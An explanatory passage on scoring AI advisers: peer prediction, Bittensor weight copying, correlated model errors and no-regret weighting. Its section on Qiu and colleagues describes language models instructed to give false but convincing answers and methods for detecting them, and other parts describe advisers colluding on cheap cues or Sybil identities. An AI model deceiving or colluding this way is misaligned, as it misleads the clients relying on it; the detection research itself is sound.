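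Numerai participants could once choose to stake only on their predictions' correlation with the target. In *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only*, Numerai complained that many large stakers did so while persistently making the fund's results worse. The average stake had returned 30.65% in a year when the fund did poorly. A participant replied that the 50 largest stakes controlled 63.3% of the Meta Model, and that the 33 of them with below-average results controlled 48.7% of it.

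Numerai proposed to pay for contribution alone. Some participants objected that everyone would then chase whatever the others had left out, with nothing to anchor the Meta Model. From January 2024, Numerai instead paid for both, at 0.5 times the correlation plus 2 times the contribution. For rounds from 6 November 2026, Numerai's *Staking* gives a formula of 8 times the correlation plus 32 times the contribution, after removing some common factors from the predictions. A model that reproduced the Meta Model and had a correlation of 0.01 would earn 8% of its stake, while one with the same correlation and a contribution of 0.005 would earn 24%, so copying still pays, but much less than adding something. Numerai also plans to reduce payouts for models whose predictions change a lot from round to round, which should make it less attractive to chase what others have left out.

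The contribution score compares a model with the combined forecast, not with other individual models. If B could see and copy A's predictions, it would at first contribute as much as A. The copies would lose value only as the stakes behind them moved the Meta Model towards A's predictions, and A's reward would fall by as much as B's. Numerai's cryptocurrency tournament includes the model being scored in the Meta Model, so a model holding all the stake would contribute nothing by this measure, however good it was.

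Numerai says its performance was most stable when it paid for contribution. But the fund has also changed its targets and trading methods, so this is weak evidence that the payments caused the stability.

Metaculus uses a Peer score based on the logarithmic score, according to its *Scores FAQ*. Mantic's *Background* gives the formula, which is each forecaster's own score minus the average score of the forecasters on the same question. This adjusts for difficulty, because everybody scores well on an easy question, but it does not penalise copying. Over the 90 suppliers, A and B each score 0.23 points per question above the average of the other three advisers.

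B would even get a good Peer score by copying the crowd. If it submitted the average of the forecasts by A, C and D, it would beat their average score by 0.14 points without knowing anything about suppliers. Averaging cancels some of the forecasters' errors, so the average forecast scores better than the forecasters do on average. Metaculus makes copying harder by hiding the community's forecast for a time after a question opens. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* recounts that an older points system let people gain points on many questions even if their forecasts were completely wrong, which rewarded them for answering as many questions as possible.

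### Bittensor and sealed reports

Bittensor is a network that pays participants in its own currency for AI services. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counts 128 active subnets in March 2026, each devoted to a task such as generating images. Within a subnet, miners do the work and validators are paid to rate it. Miners receive 41% of the newly issued currency, validators another 41%, and the subnet's owner the rest.

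A validator earns more the closer its scores are to the consensus, the stake-weighted median of all validators' scores. Scores used to be public as soon as validators submitted them, so a validator could skip the testing, calculate the median from the others' latest scores, and submit that. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* acknowledges that copiers earned more per unit of stake than any honest validator, because an honest validator sometimes disagrees with the rest. Taostats' *Weight Copying* adds that high returns attract other people's stakes, and that some miners ignore validators with little stake. A new validator therefore had a strong reason to start by copying.

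It can be hard to tell who is copying whom. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the network's developers, shows two series of scores in which each resembles an earlier stretch of the other. An honest validator with a slow connection could also look like a copier. Opentensor therefore proposed a method called commit-then-reveal, meant to make copying difficult rather than detect it.

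To stop advisers copying each other's forecasts, the client can have each adviser combine its forecast with a random number, compute a code from the two, and send only the code before the deadline. Nobody can work out the forecast from the code. Without the random number, another adviser could compute the codes for all the round percentages from 0% to 100% and see which one matched. After the deadline, each adviser reveals its forecast and random number, and the client checks that they produce the same code.

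An adviser could refuse to reveal a forecast it now regrets, so the client has to decide in advance how to score any forecast that stays sealed. Bittensor's current system avoids this problem with encryption that unlocks automatically after a set time.

Opentensor simulated a copier with 5% of the stake on 30 subnets, using just under two days of real scores. Hiding the scores for between 1 and 23 hours pushed the copier's return below the median validator's on 20 subnets. On the other ten, even the longest delay tested was not enough. A copier could instead hand its stake to an honest validator, which would keep 18% of the earnings. Copying would therefore remain worthwhile until its return fell to 82% of the median, which did not happen on any subnet. The comparison also left out the money copiers save by not testing anything.

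The method works poorly when scores barely change from day to day, because old scores are then almost as good as new ones. Bittensor acknowledges on a page updated in August 2026 that nothing can prevent copying in that case. Longer delays also slow the discovery of good new miners.

There is little evidence from outside the operators. TrustedStake, a company that places customers' stakes with validators, says the copiers' advantage is now negligible, but credits this partly to its own product (TAO Daily, *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*). *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed daily records of 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. Validators' earnings correlated at 0.80 to 0.95 with their stakes, but only at about 0.50 with how well they matched the consensus. In over half the subnets, less than 1% of the wallets held a majority of the stake, so a few large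 holders could set the median that everyone else was paid to match. The study did not measure copying, and a copier would do well on its measure of performance, which is agreement with the other validators.

Sealed forecasts would work better for the 90 suppliers than they do on Bittensor. Each delivery is a new question, so B can learn little about the next supplier from A's old forecasts. Sealing also means it doesn't matter who reports first. But A can still send B its forecasts privately, which has no downside if the same controller runs both.

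### Different advisers, same mistakes

Two advisers may give the same wrong answer without copying, because their models learned from similar data. Neither has been dishonest, and sealing their answers does not help, but the effect on the client is much the same as if one had copied the other.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and for pairs of accurate models. A client that picks the advisers with the best records may therefore get advisers that make the same mistakes.

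In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, behind the best single model at 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 99.6% of the time. The comparison with the best model slightly understates the value of voting, because a client would not know beforehand which model was best, and the vote gave weak models the same weight as strong ones.

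Two models can give the same wrong answer because they are unusually alike or because a tempting wrong option misleads many models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) presents a way to distinguish these causes. It has each model answer every question five times and counts how often a pair gives the same wrong answer. It then compares that count with the number expected from how often the other models' wrong answers coincide on that question. A client could use the same comparison to find out why two advisers made the same mistake.

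*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. It compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made almost no difference. For human forecasters, the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research.

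If three advisers have errors of the same size and a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15%. With a correlation of 0.2, the reduction would be 53%. Adding more models with the same 0.77 correlation could never reduce the variance by more than 23%. Such correlations may overstate how alike the models are, because chance in the events themselves also contributes to the errors. If two advisers both correctly give an event a 70% chance, their errors will be identical whatever happens, even though neither has made a mistake.

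Correlations also vary by task. On 500 calculation problems, *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found a correlation of 0.65 between the results of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and roughly 0.38 to 0.54 between Gemini 2.5 Flash's results and those of most other models. A client should therefore measure how often its advisers fail together on the kind of question it asks.

For example, suppose two advisers are each right on 80% of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. Now suppose their results (right or wrong) have a correlation of 0.5, and when both are wrong they choose the same option 87% of the time, as in the legal test.

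| | Share of questions | First adviser is right |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 82% | 87% |
| They disagree | 18% | 46% |

Agreement now raises the client's confidence only from 80% to 87%. Disagreement is more useful, since the first adviser is then more likely wrong than right and the client knows which answers to check. But disagreement reveals just under half of the first adviser's mistakes, because the second adviser makes the same mistake on the rest.

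A market scoring rule treats shared errors the same as copying. An adviser whose model leads it to the forecast already posted earns nothing, even if it never looked at that forecast. This is fair to the client, and it gives controllers a reason to use a different model or find information that others lack.

### Why clients don't rate

Clients can also benefit from others' ratings without writing any themselves. Suppose an honest rating takes a client $1 worth of effort and saves each of 50 later clients 10 cents. The rating saves them $5 in total, but the client that wrote it receives none of this. Of the registered Ethereum agents discussed earlier, 95% had never received a rating.

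*The Market for Evaluations* (Resnick, Avery and Zeckhauser, 1999) identifies three problems. First, evaluations are public goods, meaning everyone can use them whether or not they helped to produce them, so people produce too few. Second, the wrong people may go first. A client ordering a $50 part should try a new adviser before a client ordering $50,000 of machinery does, but each would prefer to wait for the other. Third, the right number of evaluations depends on the early results. A sixth rating adds little if the first five clients all got terrible advice, but it is worth having if their results were mixed.

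Resnick and colleagues propose a computerised market that uses prices and subsidies to obtain the right evaluations in the right order. A later laboratory experiment, *Auction Markets for Evaluations*, tested four kinds of auction for buying an evaluation that nobody would otherwise have provided. All four made the participants better off overall by about the same amount.

Paying for ratings brings in more of them, but not necessarily honest or careful ones. If a directory offered 5 cents per rating on the Base blockchain, where recording one costs about a quarter of a cent, a forger could profit from every fake. Bittensor's validators show that even well-paid raters may copy others' ratings instead of doing their own tests. The directory could base each payment on how the rating compares with other raters' ratings, and Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) show that such payments can be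 large enough to compensate raters for their effort.

A directory could instead make rating compulsory, for example by holding a $2 deposit until the client has rated the adviser. A client that would save $1 in effort by staying silent then has a reason to rate. But it can get its deposit back by giving everyone full marks, which takes no effort, and it may have to rate the advice before it knows whether the parts arrived. Compulsory rating works best where the directory asks for a fact it can check, such as the delivery date, and waits until that fact is known.

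Automation removes most of the effort of rating. In the system by Chard and colleagues, a small language model can rate each tool an agent uses, at negligible cost. Such a judge can easily detect that a tool returned an error or took too long, but it can't predict whether a supplier will deliver on Friday. The text it rates may also contain instructions meant to influence it. If the judge is prone to the same errors as the adviser, it may approve the adviser's mistakes, and a Beta score would then treat a thousand ratings by copies of that judge as independent.

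The client doesn't need a judge to score forecasts. Its software can store each forecast when it arrives, read the delivery date from the warehouse's log, and send both to a shared record. A client may still not want to share this information, because competitors could learn from the record which suppliers it uses and which adviser is worth hiring. It could hide the suppliers' names and delay publication by a few months, but by then the adviser's controller might have replaced the model that made the forecasts.

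## Scoring reports when no outcome will be known

A client can check a warehouse log to see whether the parts arrived on Friday, but it may never learn whether the supplier inspects its parts properly, since a careless supplier can be lucky for years. The client can still compare what different advisers say about the same supplier, but it needs a score that rewards them for finding out how well the supplier inspects its parts.

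Suppose the client asks two advisers whether each of its 90 suppliers inspects its parts properly. The right answer is "yes" for 70% of them, and each adviser, working independently, gets it right 80% of the time. The client could pay both advisers whenever their answers match, much as Bittensor pays validators for agreeing with the consensus. Honest answers match 68% of the time, because both advisers are right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%. If both instead say "yes" for every supplier without checking, their answers always match.

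Paying for agreement can discourage honesty even when the other adviser is honest. If 90% of suppliers inspect their parts properly, an adviser that finds a careless one should doubt its own finding and expect a 62% chance that the other adviser will say "yes". It would therefore be paid more often if it also said "yes". This happens whenever always giving the more common answer would be right more often than the adviser is. The expert in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model stops giving warnings at the same point.

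### Peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published a remedy called peer prediction in 2005. The client converts each adviser's report into a forecast of what the other adviser will say, and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule.

With a base rate of 70%, an adviser that finds "yes" can be 90% sure that the supplier inspects its parts. The chance that the other adviser also says "yes" is then 0.90 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2, or 74%. After finding "no", the same calculation gives 42%. The client therefore treats "yes" as a forecast of 74% and "no" as 42%, and uses a Brier score (lower is better) to compare the forecast with the other adviser's report. If the other adviser is honest, a false report worsens the expected score by the square of the gap between the two forecasts, about 0.10.

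This also protects an adviser with an unpopular finding. At a base rate of 90%, the client would read "no" as a 62% forecast that the other adviser will say "yes", so the adviser can report "no" without predicting that the other will too.

To convert the reports, the client has to know the base rate and the advisers' accuracy in advance, and the advisers have to agree with the client about both. If the client assumes a base rate of 70% but an adviser knows it is 90%, the adviser's true expectation after finding "no" is 62%. That is closer to 74% than to 42%, so the adviser scores better by saying "yes".

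Even a client that knows all this can't be sure of getting honest reports. Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no adviser gains by departing from it alone, but there are others. In two of them, one adviser always says "yes" and the other always says "no". The one saying "yes" scores 0.55 and would score 0.18 by switching to "no". The one saying "no" scores 0.34 and would score 0.07 by switching to "yes". Both score more than the 0.21 that honest reporting averages, and neither has to investigate anything. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, note that human participants reported truthfully in some experiments but settled on uninformative answers in another.

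### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) does not require the client to know the base rate or the advisers' accuracy. It asks each adviser for its own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer earns

ln(share of advisers who gave it / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. The adviser also receives a logarithmic score for its prediction. An answer therefore earns more the more common it is compared with what the advisers expected.

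For example, suppose that a supplier has quietly dismissed its inspectors and 40% of the advisers know. The other 60% answer "yes" and predict that 90% of advisers will do the same. Those who know answer "no", but realise that few others know and predict 70% for "yes". The average predicted share for "no" is about 16%, and the actual share is 40%, so "no" scores 0.95. "Yes" is less common than predicted and scores −0.30. The client could use these scores to choose an answer as well as to pay advisers. Here it would choose "no", even though most advisers answered "yes".

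The method encourages honesty because an adviser's own finding is evidence about what others have found. An adviser that finds "no" has reason to expect more "no" answers than advisers that find "yes" will predict. But Prelec's guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium requires an unlimited number of advisers.

Witkowski and Parkes proposed a version for small groups in 2012. It takes one adviser's prediction, moves it up if a second adviser says "yes" and down if the second says "no", and scores the adjusted prediction against a third adviser's answer. This works with three advisers but shares the weakness of the 2005 method. If all three say "yes" and predict that everyone will, the prediction stays at 100% and each of them gets a perfect score without doing any work.

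### Comparing answers across questions

A client that asks about many suppliers has another way to discourage empty agreement. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed it in 2013, and Shnayder and colleagues extended it in 2016 to questions with more than two possible answers. The client subtracts the rate at which the advisers' answers match on different questions:

score = match rate on the same question − match rate on different questions

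An honest adviser says "yes" for 62% of suppliers, correctly for 56% and mistakenly for 6%. Two honest advisers' answers about different suppliers match by chance 0.62² + 0.38² = 52.9% of the time. Their answers about the same supplier match 68% of the time, so honest advisers earn 0.68 − 0.529 = 0.151.

| What the two advisers do | Match on the same supplier | Match on different suppliers | Score |
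|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 68% | 52.9% | 0.151 |
| Both always say "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One is honest, the other always says "yes" | 62% | 62% | 0 |
| One is honest, the other copies it | 100% | 52.9% | 0.471 |

Saying "yes" every time now earns nothing, and the client can calculate the score from the reports alone. The score can also rank advisers. With a base rate b, accuracies a₁ and a₂, and errors that are independent and equally likely whether the truth is "yes" or "no", it equals

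2b(1 − b)(2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

An adviser compared with a second one that is right 80% of the time scores 0.20 if it is right 90% of the time, 0.05 if it is right 60% of the time, and 0 if it tosses a coin. The client can rank these advisers correctly without knowing any right answers. But it can't tell from the scores what the answers mean, because two advisers that both report the opposite of what they find also score 0.151.

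The last row of the table is more worrying because copying more than triples the score. The method treats all agreement beyond chance as evidence that both advisers saw the truth, so shared errors also raise it. If each adviser is still right 80% of the time but their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their answers match on 84% of suppliers and they score 0.311. Since language models tend to make the same mistakes, two advisers built on similar models could outscore two equally accurate advisers that have less in common.

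A controller could exploit this with Sybil identities. Two identities that report the same coin toss for each supplier score 0.5 against each other and 0 against honest advisers. If there are also four honest advisers, and the client averages each adviser's score over the other five, the Sybil identities average 0.10 and the honest advisers 0.09.

### Cheap shared cues

Advisers with different controllers can coordinate without communicating if they all see the same easily observed fact. Gao and colleagues give the example of students who grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully, or just glance at its length, formatting and grammatical errors. Other students will notice the same features, so a grade based on them matches the other students' grades better than a grade based on careful reading.

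The supplier's website provides a cue of this kind. Suppose half the suppliers advertise a strict inspection process, and the claim is unrelated to whether they carry it out. If both advisers repeat the claim, they match on every supplier, compared with the half expected by chance, so each scores 0.5. That is over three times what honest advisers score, and it saves them the work of investigating. An adviser that investigates while the other repeats the claim scores 0, so neither has a reason to start investigating.

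The client can counter a cue it knows about by calculating scores separately for suppliers that make the claim and suppliers that don't. Advisers that repeat the claim then give the same answer throughout each group and score 0. But they can switch to another cue, such as whether the supplier's name has an even number of letters. Gao and colleagues point out that advisers can create a cue by scrambling any description of the item.

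They also prove that no formula can rule out this problem if it must work for any group of three or more advisers without relying on knowledge of how their reports are distributed. Suppose advisers could honestly report either the results of an investigation or the claims on a website. Payments depend only on the reports, not on which kind of evidence they are based on. If one kind pays better, in some situations the client will want the other. Even if both pay equally well, advisers prefer the one that takes no effort. In some situations, then, every adviser is better off reporting the website's claims.

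The proof shows that such situations exist, but not that advisers will end up in them. If each adviser expects the others to investigate, it does best by investigating too. Human advisers might struggle to settle on the same cue when there are many to choose from. But agents built on the same language model may well default to the same shortcut, such as the obvious one of repeating what the supplier's website says.

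### Spot checks

The client can often find out the truth about a few suppliers, for example by sending an inspector to the factory. Gao and colleagues compare two ways to use such checks. The first combines them with peer prediction, scoring a report against the inspector's answer if there is one and against other advisers' reports otherwise. The second pays a fixed amount for every unchecked report, whatever the other advisers say.

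Suppose an adviser spends $5 to investigate a supplier, the client pays $100 per point, and the inspector is always right. The client scores checked reports with the multi-task score, using the inspector's answers in place of the second adviser's. An honest adviser's report matches the inspector's answer about the same supplier 80% of the time and the inspector's answer about a different supplier 54.8% of the time, so the adviser earns an average of $25.20 per checked report. An adviser that repeats the website's claim earns nothing on average.

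With fixed pay for unchecked reports, an adviser gains from investigating when the chance of a check exceeds 5/25.20, or about 20%. This holds whatever the other advisers do. The client needs about 18 inspections for its 90 suppliers, which would cost $5,400 at $300 each.

Adding peer prediction makes this more expensive. Two advisers that repeat the website's claim now earn $50 for every unchecked report, while two honest ones earn $15.12. If p is the share of suppliers that the client inspects, honesty pays both of them better only when

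25.20p + 15.12(1 − p) − 5 > 50(1 − p)

which requires p to be above 66%, or about 60 inspections and $18,000. Persuading one adviser to investigate while the other keeps repeating the claim would take 73%. Gao and colleagues prove that the simpler method never needs more checks than the combined one for any of the peer-prediction schemes they examined. In their comparison the combined scheme has to make honesty the most profitable equilibrium for everyone, because otherwise the advisers might settle on the cue. If the client is confident that its advisers can't coordinate, peer prediction can work without any inspections.

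The calculation also assumes a fixed payment per point. If the client paid $1,000 per point on checked reports, two inspections would be enough, and an honest adviser would still receive about $5 per supplier on average for its checked reports. But a single report can score −1, so an unlucky honest adviser could lose $1,000 on one supplier. The adviser would need a large stake, and the client would have to pay it extra for taking the risk. Gao and colleagues leave this out because they are considering rewards such as grades and points, which cost the organiser nothing.

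Gao and colleagues had already tried random checks, with a fixed reward for unchecked reports, in a large university class where students graded one another. They report that the system worked well over three years. They also describe a design by de Alfaro and colleagues (2015) that needs fewer checks. It arranges graders in layers, checks only the top layer against trusted answers, and uses peer prediction for the layers below. This makes honesty the only equilibrium, provided all graders know which layer they are in.

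### Choosing forecasters before the outcomes

Peer scores can also help a client that will eventually learn the outcomes but has to choose its advisers now. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) tested whether such scores can identify good forecasters before the outcomes are known. It applies the multi-task score to percentages by treating a forecast of 90% as a 90% chance of saying "yes".

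Before any parts have arrived, the client can score the delivery forecasts of A, B, C and D against each other. C and D give every supplier the same percentage, so each scores 0 with everyone. A and B score 0.16 with each other. The client would correctly rank A and B first, but A gets its score only because B copies it. If B left, A would score 0 with both C and D, and the client could not tell the three apart. The method needs at least two informed advisers, and it can't distinguish two informed advisers from one informed adviser and one that copies it.

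Wang and colleagues used 14 sets of human forecasts from two large forecasting contests and a group of studies at MIT. They calculated five peer scores for each forecaster. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of the top-scoring tenth of participants, with a minimum of ten people. Their Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so the table halves them to match the scale used so far.

| Forecasts | Average of everyone | Average of those with the best peer scores |
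|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, first set | 0.103 | 0.061–0.069 |
| Good Judgment Project, second set | 0.087 | 0.033–0.040 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, second set | 0.092 | 0.094–0.098 |
| MIT set with 20 people and 90 questions (M4a) | 0.237 | 0.261–0.268 |
| All 14 sets | 0.145 | 0.111–0.115 |

The ranges cover the five peer scores, which performed about equally well. The best one beat the plain average significantly on 10 of the 14 sets and did significantly worse on one. On the second Good Judgment set, choosing forecasters by peer score worked as well as choosing them by their actual accuracy, which nobody could have known at the time. The gains were generally larger on the Good Judgment and MIT sets, probably because each person answered more questions in those sets.

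The method failed on M4a, where the selected group did worse than someone who always said 50%. A majority vote was right on only 62% of those questions. When many people share a misconception, a peer score can favour those who hold it most consistently. But the method can sometimes work even when the majority is often wrong. On another MIT set, where the majority was right on 58% of questions, four of the five peer scores improved on the plain average.

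Participants in the seven MIT sets predicted one another's answers, so these sets also allow a comparison with a method related to the truth serum. This method doubles the average forecast and subtracts the average prediction of what others would say. Its Brier score across the seven sets was 0.21, about the same as the plain average, compared with 0.16 to 0.17 for selection by peer scores.

These results are good evidence that peer scores can identify skill among people who aren't trying to influence the scores. Wang and colleagues calculated the scores after the forecasts were made, so the forecasters had no reason to coordinate on a cue. The contest sets also had between 87 and 3,086 participants, many more than the handful of advisers a client might consult.

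What a report is compared with matters a great deal, as a failed grading scheme shows. In *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026), teams of AI agents worked on a problem in economic theory, and one team tried to design a way to make university graders honest. At least two graders would mark each student's work in a course. The scheme would score each mark against a prediction based on the student's marks in other courses and other students' marks in the same course. A reviewing agent rejected the scheme because the prediction contains no information about the specific work the grader has read.

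Suppose the other marks predict 70, but the student writes an exam worth 78. A grader that gives 78 loses points for departing from the prediction, while one that always repeats the prediction loses none. In the reviewer's numerical example, a constant mark scored −1.130 and the supposedly honest one −1.348, where higher is better. Koren warns that the mathematics in the draft is unverified, but this flaw is easy to confirm. Comparing the grader with the second grader of the same exam would avoid it, since both have seen the same work. Similarly, a client that scored reports on a supplier against the supplier's industry average would reward its advisers for behaving like C.

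### Peer prediction for language models

Two honest advisers writing in their own words will almost never produce identical text, so a client can't just count matches. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) instead tests whether one answer helps to predict another. Another language model, which can be much smaller than the advisers, makes the predictions. Its term for this model is "expert", but "predictor" describes the job better.

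All the advisers answer the same question. The method then takes them in pairs, with one adviser as the source and the other as the target. The predictor calculates how likely the target's exact answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source earns

ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 2% to 6%, the source earns ln 3, or 1.10. Long answers have far smaller probabilities, but the score depends only on the ratio. The method repeats the calculation for every pair and every predictor and adds up what each adviser earns as a source. Before each calculation, the predictor sees the target's answers to three earlier questions, and the source's answers when allowed, to learn how the target tends to answer.

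The idea is that an adviser that understands a problem can help predict both right answers and likely mistakes, while a false answer does little to help predict anything. Qiu and colleagues prove that if the advisers and predictors start from the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives advisers a higher reward. If the advisers and predictors are numerous and varied, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium even when their starting beliefs differ. The proofs assume that each adviser has one private answer to report or distort, so they don't cover advisers that coordinate on a cue that takes little effort to observe.

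#### Small predictors and large advisers

In their main tests of deception, Qiu and colleagues ran several copies of the same model, told some to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers, and measured how well the scores separated the two groups. They used 37,079 questions from 85 fields. The advisers had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers, whose count is a rough measure of its size), and the predictors had between 135 million and 7 billion.

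For comparison, the small models also acted as ordinary judges, grading each answer from 1 to 10. Against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, the judges did worse than random guessing. Peer prediction became better at detecting deception as the size gap grew, and still worked when the advisers were over 100 times as large as the predictor.

Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the predictor to a juror. A juror who can solve the case alone has little need of a witness, so an honest witness and a lying one affect the verdict about equally. A lie does more damage to the juror's predictions when the juror can't solve the case and has to rely on the witness.

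The trend is not uniform. A further test paired an honest and a deceptive copy of one model and counted how often the honest copy scored higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Predictor | Advisers: Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 360M | 79% | 80% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 80% | 76% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 77% | 75% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44% | 54% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% | 75% | 75% |

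The smallest predictors did best against the largest advisers, as the theory suggests. But size alone is a poor guide to which predictor will work, because the largest predictor did nearly as well, and the 3-billion-parameter predictor did worse than guessing against the 7-billion-parameter advisers.

#### When most advisers deceive

A score based on predicting other advisers might just reward resembling the majority. Qiu and colleagues tested this with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models and, separately, with advisers from different model families. Small predictors kept their advantage in both tests, and also against a model that had learned to mislead through ordinary training on human ratings, without instructions to deceive.

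The scores still depended on how many advisers were deceptive. With four copies of Llama 3.1 8B as advisers and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, the honest copies scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but the deceptive copies scored higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, the honest copies still scored higher against two deceivers, and the results were mixed with three. Even then, a deceiver would on the whole have scored better by switching to honesty. These experiments did not test advisers that agree on the same lie, and the paper leaves collusion to further research.

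#### Right answers, and training

A client usually wants correct answers as well as honest ones. When Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters answered the same questions, the larger ones generally received higher peer scores. Across fields, the correlation between a model's average peer score and its accuracy was 0.50. It was about 0.80 in mathematics, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, so a client that relied on the score for general-knowledge questions would tend to choose a less accurate adviser.

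For individual answers, the correlation between peer score and correctness was 0.19 with the best predictor, which had half a billion parameters, and −0.16 with a predictor of 7 billion. When a judge with 7 billion parameters graded the answers directly, its grades had a correlation of 0.24 with correctness. Even a useful score tends to have a low correlation with a right-or-wrong result, but the comparison suggests that a client with a reasonably capable judge should have it grade the answers directly, at least when the advisers are not much larger than the judge.

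Qiu and colleagues also used the scores for training. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score, without showing it any correct answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Training on an ordinary judge's grades worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. However, only one of the four models that supplied the answers had instructions to deceive, so the scores came from a mostly honest group. The same training had little effect on a model that had not first learned to deceive.

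All the models date from 2024, and the results for a 360-million-parameter predictor may not carry over to the much larger advisers of 2026. The method takes fairly little computing time to try. Scoring two 8-billion-parameter advisers on all 37,000 questions took 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 hours for a judge to grade a single adviser. The method also needs only the advisers' written answers, so a client can use it without access to their inner workings. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several predictors on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the one that works best, so the client still needs some trusted answers to choose a predictor.

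## Dividing reliance among several advisers

A client that scores its advisers can divide its reliance among them instead of picking one, and adjust the shares after each outcome. Even if it doesn't know at the start which adviser is best, it can make sure that it does not do much worse than if it had followed the best one throughout. Researchers call this shortfall "regret".

### Multiplicative weights

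The usual method is the multiplicative weights algorithm:

1. Give every adviser the same weight.
2. For each question, divide each weight by the total to get the adviser's share, and average the forecasts using these shares.
3. When the outcome arrives, calculate each adviser's loss, here its squared miss, and multiply its weight by e^(−η × loss).
4. Go on to the next question with the new weights.

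The learning rate η determines how strongly the client reacts to each outcome. The table follows three of the 90 suppliers when η is 0.5. B copies A, so the two always have equal shares.

| | Supplier 1 | Supplier 2 | Supplier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast by A and B | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Forecast by C | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Forecast by D | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Client's forecast | 86% | 56% | 86% |
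| Outcome | on time | failed | failed |
| New share of A, and of B | 25.2% | 28.9% | 28.1% |
| New share of C | 24.2% | 22.8% | 25.9% |
| New share of D | 25.3% | 19.4% | 17.9% |

D leads narrowly after the first delivery because it was the most confident and was right. It loses more than a third of its weight on the second supplier. The third supplier is one of the six failures among A's 90% forecasts, and C gains weight because it was less confident. After all 90 deliveries, A and B each have 49.3% of the weight, C has 1.3% and D has 0.1%.

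B's copying of A does little harm here because averaging two identical forecasts gives the same forecast. A client that multiplied the odds would count A's evidence twice. But if B copied D, D's forecasts would start with half the total weight instead of a quarter.

The guarantee follows from the total weight. Suppose each of N advisers starts at 1/N, so that the total is 1. If the best adviser's losses add up to L, its weight at the end is e^(−ηL)/N, and the total can't be smaller than that. With squared misses and an η of at most 0.5, each question also shrinks the total at least by the factor e^(−η × the client's loss). The client's losses therefore can't add up to more than

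L + (ln N)/η

With four advisers and an η of 0.5, the regret is at most 2.8, however many questions there are. A's squared misses over the 90 suppliers add up to 11.7, so whatever order the deliveries arrive in, the client's total is at most 14.5, an average of 0.16 per supplier. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) credits Kivinen and Warmuth with showing that regret can stay this low for squared misses.

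Many recommendations can't be averaged, such as whether to order. The client can then follow one adviser at random, with probabilities equal to the shares. For any losses between 0 and 1, its expected regret over T questions is at most

√((T ln N)/2)

if it sets η to √(8 ln N/T). A higher η would find the best adviser sooner but react too much to luck. Over 1,000 questions, the bound is about 34 for 10 advisers and 83 for a million. Sybil identities therefore weaken the guarantee slowly, because N enters only through its logarithm. If D's controller added four more advisers that always said 95%, the five together would have only 0.4% of the weight after 90 deliveries. They would start with five eighths of it, though, and could do their damage in the first few rounds. A client that knows who the controllers are can prevent this by dividing the starting weight among controllers instead of advisers.

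### What the guarantee assumes

The bound is relative to the client's best adviser, so it guarantees little if that adviser is bad. A client whose advisers all resemble D will forecast about as badly as D.

The losses also have to be scaled to fit between 0 and 1. Suppose each order gains the client $100 or loses it $300, a range of $400. Following A over 1,000 suppliers would make about $40,000. With ten advisers, the expected regret is at most 34 × $400, or about $13,600, so the client's expected profit is at least $26,400. If a single order could be ten times as large, the client would have to scale all the losses by that order's range. The bound on regret would rise to $136,000, which is more than following A would make, so it would no longer guarantee an expected profit.

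Outcomes that arrive late weaken the guarantee further. If the client asks 50 more questions before it learns an outcome, it can keep 51 separate sets of weights and rotate through them, so that each set is up to date when it is used. The client then updates each set on only about 20 of the 1,000 questions, and the bound for ten advisers rises from 34 to about 242.

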